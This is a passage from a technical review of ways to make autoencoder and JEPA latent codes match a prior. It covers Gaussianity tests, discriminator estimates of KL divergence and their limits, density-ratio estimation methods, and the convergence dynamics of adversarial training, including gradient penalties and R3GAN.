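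The reason is sampling noise. If the embeddings fill r of d dimensions evenly and have the same total variance as the target, the variance along a random direction averages 1, but differs between directions with a spread (measured as a variance) of 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)). For d = 64 and r = 48, this is 0.010. Even for a perfect Gaussian, the variance measured from N samples fluctuates with a spread of about 2/N, or 0.008 for a batch of 256, so the two are hard to tell apart. Neither spread depends on the number of directions, and using more directions did not help. With a batch of 1,024, the noise falls to 0.002, and the test did detect the 48-dimensional batches.

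The problem gets worse with more dimensions, because at a fixed ratio r/d the first spread shrinks like 1/d. At 256 dimensions, batches passed with 75% of the dimensions missing. MMD had the same weakness on the fading squares, where it could not distinguish a curled curve from a filled box using 100 codes.

The effect also appears during training. Das and Chaudhari tracked the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions that equals d when the variance is the same in all directions. For 64-dimensional embeddings on a small version of ImageNet, it was 22.6 after 40 epochs and 40.0 after 200.

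Das and Chaudhari's second objection is to the Gaussian target itself. In a Gaussian, the length of a vector is independent of its direction. But the term that makes crops agree favours short embeddings for ambiguous images, whose crops disagree, and these images lie in particular directions, between classes. Das and Chaudhari therefore match the distributions of lengths and of angles between pairs separately, and let the two depend on each other. Adding a penalty for dependence lowered accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 81.0% to 80.0%, and SIGReg reached 78.9%. On the full ImageNet, a refined version of their method reached 77.2% after 100 epochs with a large transformer, compared with 75.6% for LeJEPA.

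The first objection applies fully to generative autoencoders, but the second does not. Sampling from an autoencoder means drawing codes from the whole prior, in which length and direction are independent. If the codes in some directions were always short, long samples in those directions would land in regions without encoded data, even if the distributions of lengths and directions each matched the prior exactly. This problem does not arise for a classifier on frozen embeddings, which never samples from the prior.

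Some encoders are designed in a way that prevents their embeddings from being Gaussian. *Asymmetric Within-Document Predictive Learning for Scientific Document Representation* (2026) scales every embedding to the same length before the test, so the embeddings can at best spread evenly over a sphere. In many dimensions this is a mild restriction on any single projection, because projections of a uniform distribution on a sphere are nearly Gaussian.

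Matching the overall distribution also does not make embeddings informative. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) proves that text embeddings can approach an isotropic Gaussian while the embedding of a context retains almost no information about the embedding of its continuation. An autoencoder's reconstruction error at least keeps the codes from losing information about the input, but a JEPA has no such term.

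## How accurately a discriminator measures the mismatch

Training an encoder against a discriminator uses only the gradient of the discriminator's output, but measuring how far the codes are from the prior also requires the output's value. In 2018, Rosca and colleagues at DeepMind tested both uses on VAEs whose posteriors have a known formula. This let them compute the true KL divergence from codes to prior by brute force and compare it with the discriminator's estimate.

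### The gap that variational autoencoders leave

The brute-force method, which makes a full pass over the dataset for each sampled code, gave the CIFAR-10 gaps mentioned earlier: 44.7 nats with the simple model of pixel values and 256.7 with the expressive one. The simple model behaves like a Gaussian with its standard deviation s fixed at 1, while the expressive one can learn s. A pixel error of size e adds e²/(2s²) to the reconstruction loss, so the same error adds 100 times as much at s = 0.1 as at s = 1, and training pushes the encoder to store more detail.

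An appendix caption describes the same two numbers as the KL term of the training loss, which also contains the mutual information. If the caption is right, the true gaps are smaller by the mutual information, which is at most log 50,000, or 10.8 nats, because CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The gaps would still be at least 33.9 and 245.9 nats.

Rosca and colleagues tried a more flexible posterior, replacing the Gaussian with a normalizing flow, a chain of invertible transformations that can turn a Gaussian into almost any density. With 160-dimensional codes, the flow brought no improvement on CIFAR-10, CelebA or ColorMNIST, a version of MNIST with coloured digits.

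To see what the decoder does in the neglected parts of the prior, they also drew many codes from the prior, ranked them by q(z), and decoded those with the lowest density. The digits had unusually thick strokes, and the faces and photographs had mostly white backgrounds. These codes came from all over the prior. On CelebA and CIFAR-10, the odd images had a higher ELBO under the VAE than real ones.

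### Discriminators against a known answer

For the main test, Rosca and colleagues froze trained VAEs and trained discriminators with 5,000 units per layer to distinguish codes from prior samples. They estimated the KL divergence by averaging the discriminator's logit over the codes, where a positive logit indicates a code.

| VAE | KL by brute force (nats) | Discriminator estimates | Estimate with noise added to activations |
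|---|---|---|---|
| ColorMNIST, 50 code dimensions | 12.3 | 2.3 to 3.3 | 25,812.8 |
| CelebA, 100 code dimensions | 100.3 | 14.8 to 19.0 | 720,140.9 |

Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition supports the brute-force values. The average per-input KL of the CelebA model was 112.37 nats, and the mutual information cannot exceed the natural logarithm of the number of images (162,770), which is 12.0. The aggregate KL is therefore at least about 100.4 nats. The brute-force value agrees with this bound to within rounding and sampling error.

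The discriminators' estimates were less than a fifth of this gap. Adding layers helped a little, raising the estimate on CelebA from 14.8 with five layers to 18.1 with ten at the same learning rate. Dropout and a penalty on the discriminator's gradient, two common ways of keeping a classifier smooth, changed little. Rosca and colleagues describe these discriminators as trained to optimality, but a truly optimal discriminator would give the exact value, so this can only mean that further training did not help.

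Noise in the activations made the discriminator a better classifier but also much more confident, and its estimate of the KL divergence became far too large. So the average logit is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the KL divergence. It tends to be too low for ordinary networks, but it can also be too high.

Three other estimates used density models fitted to the codes: a mixture of Gaussians, a normalizing flow and a recurrent network that predicts each coordinate from the previous ones. All three were also below the minimum that the decomposition allows, though the recurrent network's estimate was the closest to it. The aggregated posterior is evidently a complicated distribution, which makes the classifier's task hard for reasons other than the size of the mismatch.

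### A wrong estimate can still train an encoder

If a discriminator's logit were one fifth of the true logit everywhere, its KL estimate would be five times too small, but its slope would still move every code in the right direction. Rosca and colleagues tested whether this happens using pairs of random Gaussians in 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 dimensions, for which the KL divergence has a formula.

In the first experiment, both Gaussians stayed fixed and only the discriminator was trained. The second also trained the mean and covariance of one Gaussian, using the discriminator's gradient to lower the estimated divergence, as when training an encoder. The estimates were inaccurate in every dimension, but the true divergence still fell during training in 1 and 10 dimensions.

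In 1,000 dimensions, learning failed in every setting, even with a discriminator of 100 million parameters. Five discriminator updates per step did not help there, although they sped up learning in lower dimensions. The results for 100 dimensions are less clear. Learning diverged according to the appendix text, but according to the captions it converged at the lower of two discriminator learning rates.

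### Codes with thousands of dimensions

The same limit appeared in real autoencoders. Rosca and colleagues trained VAEs and adversarial autoencoders with 1,000 and 10,000 code dimensions. The VAEs needed no changes to their networks. The adversarial autoencoders struggled on ColorMNIST and failed completely on CelebA, even with a larger discriminator. (The CelebA images in the appendix come from models with 8,000 dimensions.)

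The closed-form penalty increases with each dimension in which a posterior differs from N(0, 1), so a VAE with surplus dimensions leaves most of them at exactly that distribution, and its decoder ignores them. On ColorMNIST with 1,000 dimensions, only a few of the VAE's dimensions carried information. The adversarial autoencoder used all 1,000, because its penalty applies only to the mixture of posteriors.

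This difference also explains why the posterior variance vanished. In any one dimension, the variance of the mixture is the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance, and this total must be 1 to match the prior. An unused VAE dimension reaches 1 with means fixed at 0 and posterior variance 1. Means with variance 1 and no noise do just as well against the discriminator, and the incentive to drop noise, already seen with the kernel penalty, favours them. Rosca and colleagues found that the adversarial autoencoder's variances collapsed to zero and that its means spread much more widely than the VAE's. A classifier trained on the codes is therefore likely to behave differently for the two models.

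Researchers who use a discriminator lose a reliable way to monitor training. A VAE's ELBO rises during training, and its final value can be compared with those of other likelihood models. When a discriminator estimates the KL term, its errors carry over to the estimated bound. These errors are larger during training because the discriminator lags behind the encoder. On ColorMNIST, the estimated bounds did not track training progress, so researchers had to judge the models by image quality.

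The image comparisons also give indirect evidence that the codes failed to match the prior. Rosca and colleagues added a second discriminator, for images, to an adversarial autoencoder. One version applied it only to reconstructions, and the other also applied it to images decoded from prior samples. The second version was consistently better. If the codes had matched the prior, the two kinds of image would have had the same distribution, and adding the second kind would not have helped.

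None of the hybrids of VAEs and generative adversarial networks produced better images than ordinary adversarial networks, and the hybrids were more sensitive to their settings. The comparison left out adversarial variational Bayes, which had done badly in early trials. Those trials are weak evidence about the full method because they did not use adaptive contrast, the remedy that Mescheder and colleagues had found necessary on MNIST.

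### Why samples cannot reveal a large ratio

A KL divergence is an average log density ratio, so at 44.7 nats the codes' density at a typical code is about e^44.7, or 3 × 10¹⁹, times the prior's. Even at 33.9 nats, the ratio would be about 5 × 10¹⁴. A prior sample lands among the codes so rarely that no training run will include such a sample. The discriminator therefore receives codes from one region and prior samples from another, and any function that separates them has a loss close to zero.

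The classification loss then has almost no gradient toward the right value. Suppose the discriminator outputs a logit of 23 for a code, a ratio of about 10¹⁰. The gradient of the loss with respect to that logit is about 10⁻¹⁰, so training effectively stops long before the logit reaches 44.7. *Statistical applications of contrastive learning* (2022) illustrates the same effect with a 10-dimensional standard normal and a wider Gaussian. As the second Gaussian widens, the loss becomes flatter around its minimum, so a small error in the loss corresponds to a larger error in the ratio.

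McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that a better loss cannot remove the problem. They consider any method that uses N samples to compute a lower bound on the KL divergence, where the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for any two distributions. For KL(q||p), with N samples of p, such a method returns at most ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ, even if it knows q exactly. With 50,000 samples, the limit is 10.8 nats.

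The proof replaces p with a slightly different distribution,

p̃ = (1 − 1/N) p + (1/N) q.

Since p̃ is at least q/N everywhere, KL(q||p̃) is at most ln N. A trustworthy method must therefore return at most ln N on samples of p̃, except with probability δ. But with probability at least 1/4, N draws from p̃ include none from the q part, and in that case they are distributed exactly like N draws from p. So the method can return more than ln N on samples of p with probability at most 4δ, since otherwise it would do so on samples of p̃ with probability above δ. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) restates the result for n samples from each distribution, which is closer to the discriminator's situation.

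The prior can supply fresh samples at every step, so N is not the size of the dataset, but this helps very little because the limit grows with the logarithm of N. Guaranteeing a gap of 44.7 nats would take about 3 × 10¹⁹ samples. The CelebA discriminators received 32 million prior samples if they trained for 500,000 steps with the usual batches of 64, and the logarithm of that number is 17.3. Their estimates of 14.8 to 19.0 nats are close to this, though that may be a coincidence, since the average logit carries no guarantee and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. The ColorMNIST estimates of about 3 nats are far below any such limit, so sample size cannot explain them.

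The theorem's limit can also be avoided when the prior has a known formula, as a standard normal does, because the theorem assumes that p is known only through samples. KL(q||p) is the average of −log p(z) over codes, which is easy to compute, minus the entropy of q. The cross-entropy of any density model fitted to the codes, measured on fresh codes, gives an upper limit on that entropy, and so a lower limit on the KL divergence that can be far above ln N. McAllester and Stratos recommend cross-entropy estimates for mutual information for the same reason. The three density models of Rosca and colleagues gave estimates of this kind, which fell short because the models did not fit the codes well enough. This approach does not work for priors that are available only as samples, which were one of the original reasons for using a discriminator.

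### A chain of easier classifiers

Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, named this problem the density chasm. In their experiments, classifiers estimated ratios well up to a KL divergence of about 20 nats and often failed badly beyond it. They then tested a case where neither the network nor the optimizer could cause the error. They compared a Gaussian with standard deviation 10⁻⁶ to a standard normal, using a classifier of the correct form with a single unknown parameter, which they fitted by grid search. With 10,000 samples, the best value was still far from the true one.

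The KL divergence in this example is only 13.3 nats. But there is only about a 1.6% chance that any of the 10,000 samples from the wide distribution falls within two standard deviations of the narrow peak, so the data usually contain no information about the ratio there. More data helps slowly, since the error fell roughly linearly as the sample size grew exponentially.

Their remedy puts intermediate distributions between the two. With q as p₀ and the prior as pₘ, the ratio is a product,

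q(z)/p(z) = (p₀/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ₋₁/pₘ).

Samples from the intermediate distributions come from mixing a random pair, z₀ from q and zₘ from p:

zₖ = √(1 − αₖ²) z₀ + αₖ zₘ,

where αₖ rises from 0 to 1. One classifier learns each ratio between neighbours, and the sum of their logits estimates the whole log ratio. In the one-dimensional example, three intermediate Gaussians whose widths grow by equal factors would each be about 32 times as wide as the one before. Each of the four classifiers would then face a gap of about 3 nats, which 10,000 samples can easily cover.

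On this problem the chain was more accurate with 100 samples than a single classifier with 100,000. On pairs of correlated Gaussian variables in up to 320 dimensions, it stayed accurate up to 80 nats, while the single classifier became very inaccurate above 20. Rhodes and colleagues also used the chain to learn the density of MNIST images as a correction to a Gaussian. The single classifier barely improved on the Gaussian's 2.01 bits per pixel, while the chain reached about 1.35, a gain of roughly 360 nats per image. In a variant of this experiment, changing the number of intermediate distributions from 5 to 30 made little difference.

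The chain has a weakness in principle, because each classifier trains on samples from two neighbouring distributions but the final estimate evaluates all the classifiers at the same point. A classifier near the prior end must therefore give sensible outputs for codes unlike any it was trained on. Rhodes and colleagues did not find this harmful, and they suspect that sharing most of the network's layers among the classifiers helps. They did not try the method in adversarial training, where every classifier would have to adapt as the encoder changed.

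### Leaving less for the discriminator to estimate

Another way to avoid large ratios is to compute part of the KL divergence exactly. *Variational Autoencoder with Implicit Optimal Priors*, by Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, uses the aggregated posterior q(z) as the VAE's prior. It computes the KL divergence from the encoder's distribution to a standard normal in closed form, and trains a discriminator only to estimate the log ratio of q(z) to that normal. This discriminator takes only the 40-dimensional code as input, while a direct estimate would also need the image, which has hundreds of dimensions.

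The discriminator overfits easily because the training codes come from a finite set of images. Takahashi and colleagues therefore used dropout and trained the discriminator for ten epochs per autoencoder epoch. They compared this model with a VAE that has a standard normal prior and with the VampPrior, which models the aggregated posterior explicitly as a mixture of the posteriors of several hundred learned artificial inputs. The table gives average test log-likelihoods over eight runs. The first two datasets are binary images of handwritten characters, and the others are greyscale images of a face and of tissue samples.

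| Prior | MNIST | OMNIGLOT | FreyFaces | Histopathology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | −85.84 | −111.39 | 1382.53 | 1081.53 |
| VampPrior | −83.90 | −110.53 | 1392.62 | 1083.11 |
| Implicit optimal prior | −83.21 | −108.48 | 1396.27 | 1087.42 |

The implicit prior scored highest on all four datasets, although its lead over the VampPrior on FreyFaces was within the variation between runs. On MNIST, training with the implicit prior was 2.83 times faster than with the VampPrior.

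The likelihoods in the last row depend on the discriminator, and Takahashi and colleagues mark them as approximate. The density of the implicit prior is N(z; 0, I) multiplied by the estimated ratio. If this product integrates to more than 1, every likelihood computed from it is too high. The ratio can also grow more easily than in an ordinary VAE. By Hoffman and Johnson's decomposition, the average penalty is now just the mutual information, so the codes can drift away from the standard normal without being penalized, and the mismatch the discriminator has to measure can grow during training. The gains of 0.7 to 4.3 nats over the VampPrior are small enough for such errors to matter.

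The design also does not allow direct sampling. Generating an image requires encoding a data point and decoding the resulting code, so the training data are still needed.

Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, also kept the closed-form penalty, but added a discriminator for a different purpose. They wanted each code dimension to correspond to one independent property of the image, such as size or position. Their model, FactorVAE, maximizes

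ELBO − γ KL(q(z) || q(z₁) q(z₂) ⋯ q(z_d)),

where the second term is the total correlation. It is zero only when the code dimensions are independent. For a prior with independent dimensions, the aggregate divergence splits exactly into two parts,

KL(q(z)||p(z)) = total correlation + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ)||p(zⱼ)),

so the discriminator estimates only the part due to dependence between dimensions.

Kim and Mnih generate comparison samples with almost no extra computation. They encode a batch of images and then shuffle each code dimension separately across the batch, which keeps the distribution of every dimension and destroys the dependence between dimensions. The original and shuffled codes have the same range and spread in each dimension, so they overlap far more than codes and prior samples might. With 10 code dimensions, batches of 64 were enough for stable training, even with a strong six-layer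 discriminator.

Approximating q(z) with a batch of posteriors, instead of using a discriminator, gave negative estimates of the total correlation even with batches of 10,000 images. The total correlation is a KL divergence, so it cannot be negative. The posteriors had become so narrow that a code from one image had almost no density under the other images' posteriors.

The main test used 737,280 drawings that vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. To score a model, one fixes a single property, varies the others, and finds the code dimension that varies least. The score is how accurately that dimension identifies the fixed property. At about the same reconstruction error, the best FactorVAE setting averaged about 0.82 and the best β-VAE about 0.73. On coloured three-dimensional scenes, the best scores were similar, but FactorVAE had a lower reconstruction error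 (3,515 against 3,570).

Neither method captured shape reliably, and better scores didn't always mean a better generative model. On the drawings, the best-scoring FactorVAE had a log-likelihood of −51.9, compared with −46.1 for the best-scoring β-VAE and −43.3 for an ordinary VAE. A low total correlation alone isn't evidence of useful codes, since codes that ignore the image completely have a total correlation of zero.

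Kim and Mnih found that their discriminator consistently underestimated the total correlation, as Rosca and colleagues had found for the aggregate divergence. The true value still fell throughout training, and fell further with a larger γ. With 10 dimensions, this is the same pattern as in the synthetic Gaussians. When Kim and Mnih trained an adversarial autoencoder on the drawings with a standard normal target, it scored somewhat lower than FactorVAE. They suggest that encouraging independence directly is better than matching one particular distribution with independent dimensions.

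### Ratio estimation in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly developed the chain of intermediate distributions. *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields* (2026) lists the current remedies for distributions that are far apart: classifiers on intermediate distributions, score matching along a continuous path, and invertible networks that map both distributions into a shared space where they are closer.

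The continuous version takes the chain to infinitely many steps. If p_t moves smoothly from the prior at t = 0 to the codes at t = 1, then

log q(z)/p(z) = ∫₀¹ ∂ₜ log p_t(z) dt.

The integrand is the time score, the rate at which the log density at z changes along the path. It has no formula, because p_t is a mixture over all the codes. An earlier training objective worked without a formula, but it required differentiating the network twice, which is slow.

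Yu, Klami and colleagues (2025), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths*, instead condition on one endpoint. Given a code z₁, the path from a standard normal is N(αₜz₁, (1 − αₜ²)I), and its time score has a formula. The network learns to predict this score from the noisy point alone. Least-squares regression averages the score over all the codes that could have led to the point, and this average is exactly the time score of the mixture. Training was several times faster than with the earlier objective. The method suits latent codes well because one end of the path is already a standard normal.

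In theory every smooth path gives the same ratio, but in practice the choice of path affects the estimate. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Minimum Variance Path Principle*, trace this to the variance of the time score along the path, which earlier work had treated as a constant. They derive a formula for this variance and learn a path that makes it small. The true error equals the trainable loss plus the variance, and for a perfect network the loss is exactly minus the variance, so the error is zero on any path. Lowering the variance can therefore help only an imperfect network, and Chen and colleagues themselves present it as a heuristic that improves accuracy in experiments.

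Integrating along the path also requires many network evaluations for each ratio. *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2026) replaces the numerical integration with a partly analytic one-step approximation. *Diffusion Secant Alignment for Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) reports results with two evaluations on high-dimensional test distributions. When the true mutual information was 40 nats, its mean squared error was 0.72 (an error of less than one nat), compared with 1,215.69 (about 35 nats) for an earlier continuous method. The comparison disadvantages the earlier method, which was designed for many more evaluations, but it shows how much accuracy depends on the integration.

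Using a bounded quantity avoids the explosion in the density ratio. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* compares p with the equal mixture of p and q, so the ratio never exceeds 2. In its experiments, estimates of the ordinary ratio fell far below the true value where q is close to zero, even for one-dimensional Gaussians, while the relative ratio was more robust. The relative ratio is exactly twice the output of the original 2014 discriminator, D = p/(p + q), so that discriminator already estimates a bounded quantity. The problem arises when D is converted to the odds, p/q. However, D is almost zero at a typical code whether the gap is 44.7 nats or 256.7, so a bounded measure cannot rank two models that are both far from the prior.

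For methods that use the odds, *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (November 2026), a survey, concludes that a discriminator's output can be trusted as a ratio only after separate calibration checks. One basic check is whether the estimated ratio q/p averages 1 over samples from the prior. This check is also unreliable when the two distributions barely overlap, because the average then depends on prior samples so rare that none appear in the test.

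## Why alternating training can circle instead of settling

A discriminator can badly underestimate a mismatch and still move the codes in the right direction, but training may not settle even then. Ordinary training minimizes one fixed loss, which keeps falling if the steps are small enough. In adversarial training, each network's update changes the other network's loss, so the two can circle the solution without reaching it.

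### A model with two parameters

The smallest example has one parameter per network. The codes follow N(a, s²), the prior is N(0, s²), and the encoder can change only a. The discriminator's logit for a sample z is bz, and prior samples have label 1. Training should end at a = b = 0, where the codes match the prior and the discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. This example is an illustration rather than a published experiment, but its rates agree with published formulas.

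The encoder uses the non-saturating loss, so it raises the average of log σ(bz) over the codes. The gradient is the average of b σ(−bz), or about b/2 near the solution. The discriminator's gradient is the average of z σ(−bz) over the prior minus the average of z σ(bz) over the codes. Since σ(u) ≈ ½ + u/4 for small u, the first average is −(s²/4)b and the second is a/2 + (s²/4)b. If time t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, then

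da/dt = b/2
db/dt = −a/2 − (s²/2)b.

Suppose the codes lie too far to the right, so a is positive. Then b falls below zero, which moves the codes left. When they reach a = 0, b is still negative, so they overshoot, and they don't turn around until b rises above zero again.

The term −(s²/2)b acts as friction on the discriminator's slope b. Once the codes match the prior, a sloping logit only causes misclassification. If the samples are widely spread, this raises the discriminator's loss a lot and the discriminator soon flattens, but samples bunched near zero hardly constrain the slope.

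The two equations have rates (−s² ± √(s⁴ − 4))/4, whose real part determines how fast the error shrinks and whose imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. For s² = 1 the rates are −0.25 ± 0.43i. One turn takes 14.5 time units and leaves less than 3% of the error, so the system spirals in. As s² goes to 0, the rates approach ±0.5i, which is pure rotation.

With finite steps, the order of the updates matters. At s² = 0 and a step of 0.1, simultaneous updates multiply the distance from the solution by √(1 + 0.05²) per step, because each network uses the other's old parameter. This 0.125% increase compounds to about 3.5-fold growth over 1,000 steps. With alternating updates, the second network uses the first one's new parameter, and the two parameters stay on a closed loop.

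### The Dirac-GAN and local stability

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, 2018) analysed the case s² = 0, called the Dirac-GAN, in which all the data lie at 0, the generator outputs a single point, and the discriminator is linear. They proved that a² + b² stays constant with the original loss and infinitely small steps. With simultaneous updates, it increases at every learning rate.

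Under the non-saturating loss, terms that the linear equations drop create a weak inward drift. With infinitely small steps, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, so the cycling eventually fades, but this takes longer than most training runs. In the two-parameter model, an error of 0.1 takes about 2,400 time units to halve, or 24,000 steps of size 0.1, and the next halving takes four times as long. With simultaneous steps of 0.1, the drift only stops the error from growing past about 0.45.

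Nagarajan and Kolter (2017), in *Gradient descent GAN optimization is locally stable*, had already shown when the friction is sufficient. Their theorem says that training that starts near a solution converges to it exponentially fast, for small enough steps, under four conditions:

- At the solution, the generator matches the target and the discriminator's logit is zero on it.
- The loss function is curved at zero, as the logistic loss is.
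- Any small parameter change that leaves the set of solutions has a detectable effect.
- All nearby generators have the same support as the target, meaning that they put mass on the same region.

The Dirac-GAN violates the last condition because any movement of the generated point takes it off the data. In the two-parameter model, their bound on the convergence rate equals the real part found above, −s²/4.

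Nie and Patel (2018), in *Towards a Better Understanding and Regularization of GAN Training Dynamics*, studied the same Gaussian model to see how long convergence takes. For a variance of 0.01, they found that simultaneous updates need at least on the order of 10,000 steps, multiplied by the logarithm of the required accuracy. In the two-parameter model, simultaneous updates diverge if the step size exceeds 2s², here 0.02. At the best step size, 0.01, they take about 184,000 steps to cut the error tenfold. Alternating updates remain stable at a step size of 0.1 and need about 9,200 steps for the same reduction.

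### Why Gaussian codes should be easier than images

Images probably fill only a thin subset of pixel space. The discriminator can therefore slope steeply in directions leading off that subset, even when the generator is already correct, because no data lie there to penalize the slope. Mescheder and colleagues consider this a main source of instability in practice. Data concentrated near a thin subset are almost as difficult. *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, found rates close to those of pure rotation for a ring of narrow Gaussians.

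A standard normal prior has density everywhere and variance 1 in every direction, so any slope in the discriminator causes errors on prior samples. If the codes also have density everywhere, the two distributions have the same support. The designer can also choose the prior's variance, s². In the two-parameter model, rotation stops at s² = 2, and a much wider prior prevents circling but slows convergence. With a standard deviation of 5, which Makhzani and colleagues used for MNIST, the slower rate is only −0.02. This number is only a rough guide because a real discriminator can rescale its inputs.

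Training can also circle when the prior is thin. In the semi-supervised adversarial autoencoder, one discriminator compares class probabilities with one-hot vectors, which are ten isolated points, so this case is close to the Dirac-GAN.

The codes may also be thin when the prior is not, for example when a deterministic encoder has more dimensions than the data need. Suppose all codes lie at 0 and the prior is N(0, 1). With the logit bz, the friction coefficient falls only from 0.5 to 0.25, because the prior samples still contribute 0.25. But a flexible discriminator can have a slope only near the codes. If its logit is bz within 0.3 of zero and flat beyond that, the logit is small on every prior sample, so the prior samples constrain b only weakly and the coefficient falls to 0.019. The push on the codes is as strong as before, so they circle many times before they settle. This may be why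 the curve of codes kept moving in the adversarial runs of Rubenstein and colleagues, though they did not test the cause.

### What the model leaves out

The model's discriminator starts with the right form and adjusts a single number, whereas a real one has to learn where the codes and the prior differ while the encoder keeps changing. If the encoder responds to a discriminator that is τ time units out of date, the friction coefficient falls by about τ/4 for small τ. Simultaneous updates introduce a delay of one step, which is why they diverge when the step size exceeds 2s².

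The reconstruction loss also moves the codes. Suppose it pulls their mean towards a value c with strength k, which adds −k(a − c) to the first equation. For positive k, this damps the encoder's motion but also shifts the resting point. With s² = 1, c = 1 and k = 0.1, training settles at a = 0.17 and b = −0.17. The codes do not quite match the prior, and the discriminator's slope stays nonzero because it must balance the pull.

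Reconstruction can also destabilize training. If it drives the codes away from the solution, k is negative, and in this example training diverges once k falls below −0.5. The decoder also adapts, so c drifts towards the codes. Reconstruction's pull on the mean may therefore fade, but its pressure to remove noise from the codes remains.

### What each remedy changes

The table lists how many encoder updates the two-parameter model needs to cut the error tenfold under each of the usual remedies. The counts come from the linear equations, with s² = 0.01 and alternating steps of 0.1.

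| Change to training | Encoder updates |
|---|---|
| None | 9,200 |
| Five discriminator updates per encoder update | 1,840 |
| Discriminator learning rate ten times higher | 920 |
| Wasserstein loss | never |
| Gradient penalty of weight 0.25 | 180 |
| Gradient penalty of weight 10 | 920 |
| Noise of variance 0.5 on codes and prior samples | 180 |

Taking five discriminator steps per encoder step saves only encoder updates. Friction acts only when the discriminator updates, so this schedule still takes about 9,200 discriminator updates. At s² = 0 there is no friction, and Mescheder and colleagues proved that extra discriminator steps leave the pair circling. The discriminator also has no optimum to reach in that case, because a steeper slope always separates two points better.

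**Separate learning rates.** If the discriminator learns r times as fast as the encoder, friction grows by a factor of r but rotation speed by only √r. Rotation stops once r reaches 4/s⁴, which is 4 for s² = 1 and 40,000 for s² = 0.01. Mescheder and colleagues found that separate rates did not help on the Dirac-GAN.

*Convergence of two-timescale gradient descent ascent dynamics* (2025) derives convergence rates for quadratic games as a function of this ratio. *Stochastic Gradient Descent Ascent is Suboptimal for Nonconvex-PŁ Min-Max Games* (2026) studies a broad class of games with noisy gradients, in which the discriminator's distance from its optimum is bounded by its squared gradient. No ratio of smaller order than κ², where κ is the condition number, guarantees convergence for every game in this class. Ratios far above κ² slow training, because the encoder's steps become too small or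 the noise from large discriminator steps accumulates in the encoder. In the two-parameter model, κ is about 1/s², so the threshold for stopping rotation is also proportional to κ².

A Wasserstein GAN replaces the logistic loss with the difference between the discriminator's average outputs on the two distributions, and limits the discriminator's slope (a Lipschitz constraint). This gives useful gradients when the distributions do not overlap, but the loss has no curvature, so there is no friction at any s². Nagarajan and Kolter showed this with a uniform distribution on [−1, 1], where the Wasserstein GAN orbited the solution and the original GAN converged.

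A common way to limit the slope is the penalty λ E(‖∇D‖ − 1)², computed at random points between real and generated samples. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025) notes that this is only a soft constraint. The penalty also pulls the slope towards 1, whereas the solution needs a slope of 0. Mescheder and colleagues proved that this method, WGAN-GP, does not settle when training the Dirac-GAN with a fixed number of discriminator updates per generator update. It still trained well on CIFAR-10 images, perhaps because it circled close to the solution.

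**Gradient penalties centred on zero.** *Image Generation Models* (2026), a technical history, describes these penalties and added noise as the two ways to ensure local convergence. The penalties, called R1 and R2, are

R1 = (γ/2) E over real samples of ‖∇D‖², and R2 = (γ/2) E over generated samples of ‖∇D‖².

In the two-parameter model, the gradient of the logit is b everywhere. A penalty of weight g therefore adds −gb to the discriminator's equation, which raises the friction coefficient from s²/2 to s²/2 + g. Rotation stops when this sum reaches 1. Above 1, the discriminator reacts too weakly and training slows, as the table shows for a weight of 10.

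Mescheder and colleagues proved that either penalty, R1 or R2, gives local convergence under suitable conditions, even when the data lie on a thin subset of the space. They tested both on four two-dimensional distributions with six network designs. R1 and R2 performed about equally well, and slightly better than WGAN-GP or no penalty. The points in these tests have as few dimensions as small latent codes, but they came from a generator trained without a reconstruction loss. R1 also kept training stable on images from all 1,000 ImageNet classes, where training without a penalty soon collapsed.

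In an autoencoder, the penalty also weakens the discriminator slope that keeps the codes near the prior when reconstruction pulls them away. In the example with c = 1, a penalty of weight 1 moves the resting point from 0.17 to 0.38, so the codes match the prior less well. In adversarial variational Bayes, the penalty also biases the KL estimate. The ideal discriminator there is the log ratio of posterior to prior, which is not flat, but the penalty pulls its slope toward zero.

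Adding noise of variance v to both the codes and the prior samples raises s² by v, so it provides the same friction as a penalty of weight v/2. The noise should be added only to the discriminator's input, because reconstruction training tends to remove noise that the encoder adds. However, noise also makes small differences between the codes and the prior harder to detect.

Two further remedies penalize gradients with respect to the networks' weights instead of the discriminator's input. Nagarajan and Kolter add the squared norm of the discriminator's gradient to the generator's loss, so that the generator's update accounts for the discriminator's response. *The Numerics of GANs* introduces consensus optimization, which penalizes the squared gradients of both networks. On CIFAR-10, consensus optimization kept the losses almost constant, while alternating updates made them fluctuate strongly.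 Mescheder and colleagues later warned that it can create false solutions in deep networks.

Gradient extrapolation takes a trial step and then updates from the original point, using the gradient at the trial point. At s² = 0 with steps of 0.1, the endless loop becomes an inward spiral, and the error falls tenfold in about 1,800 steps. *RAMPAGE* (2026) develops a randomized version of such methods and uses a Dirac-GAN with an infinitely wide discriminator as an example.

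### R3GAN

The most prominent recent attempt to make GAN training settle is R3GAN, which Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, developed for images. It uses a relativistic loss, an idea from *The relativistic discriminator* (2018). The discriminator scores each generated sample relative to a real one:

E of f(D(generated) − D(real)), with f(u) = −log(1 + e⁻ᵘ).

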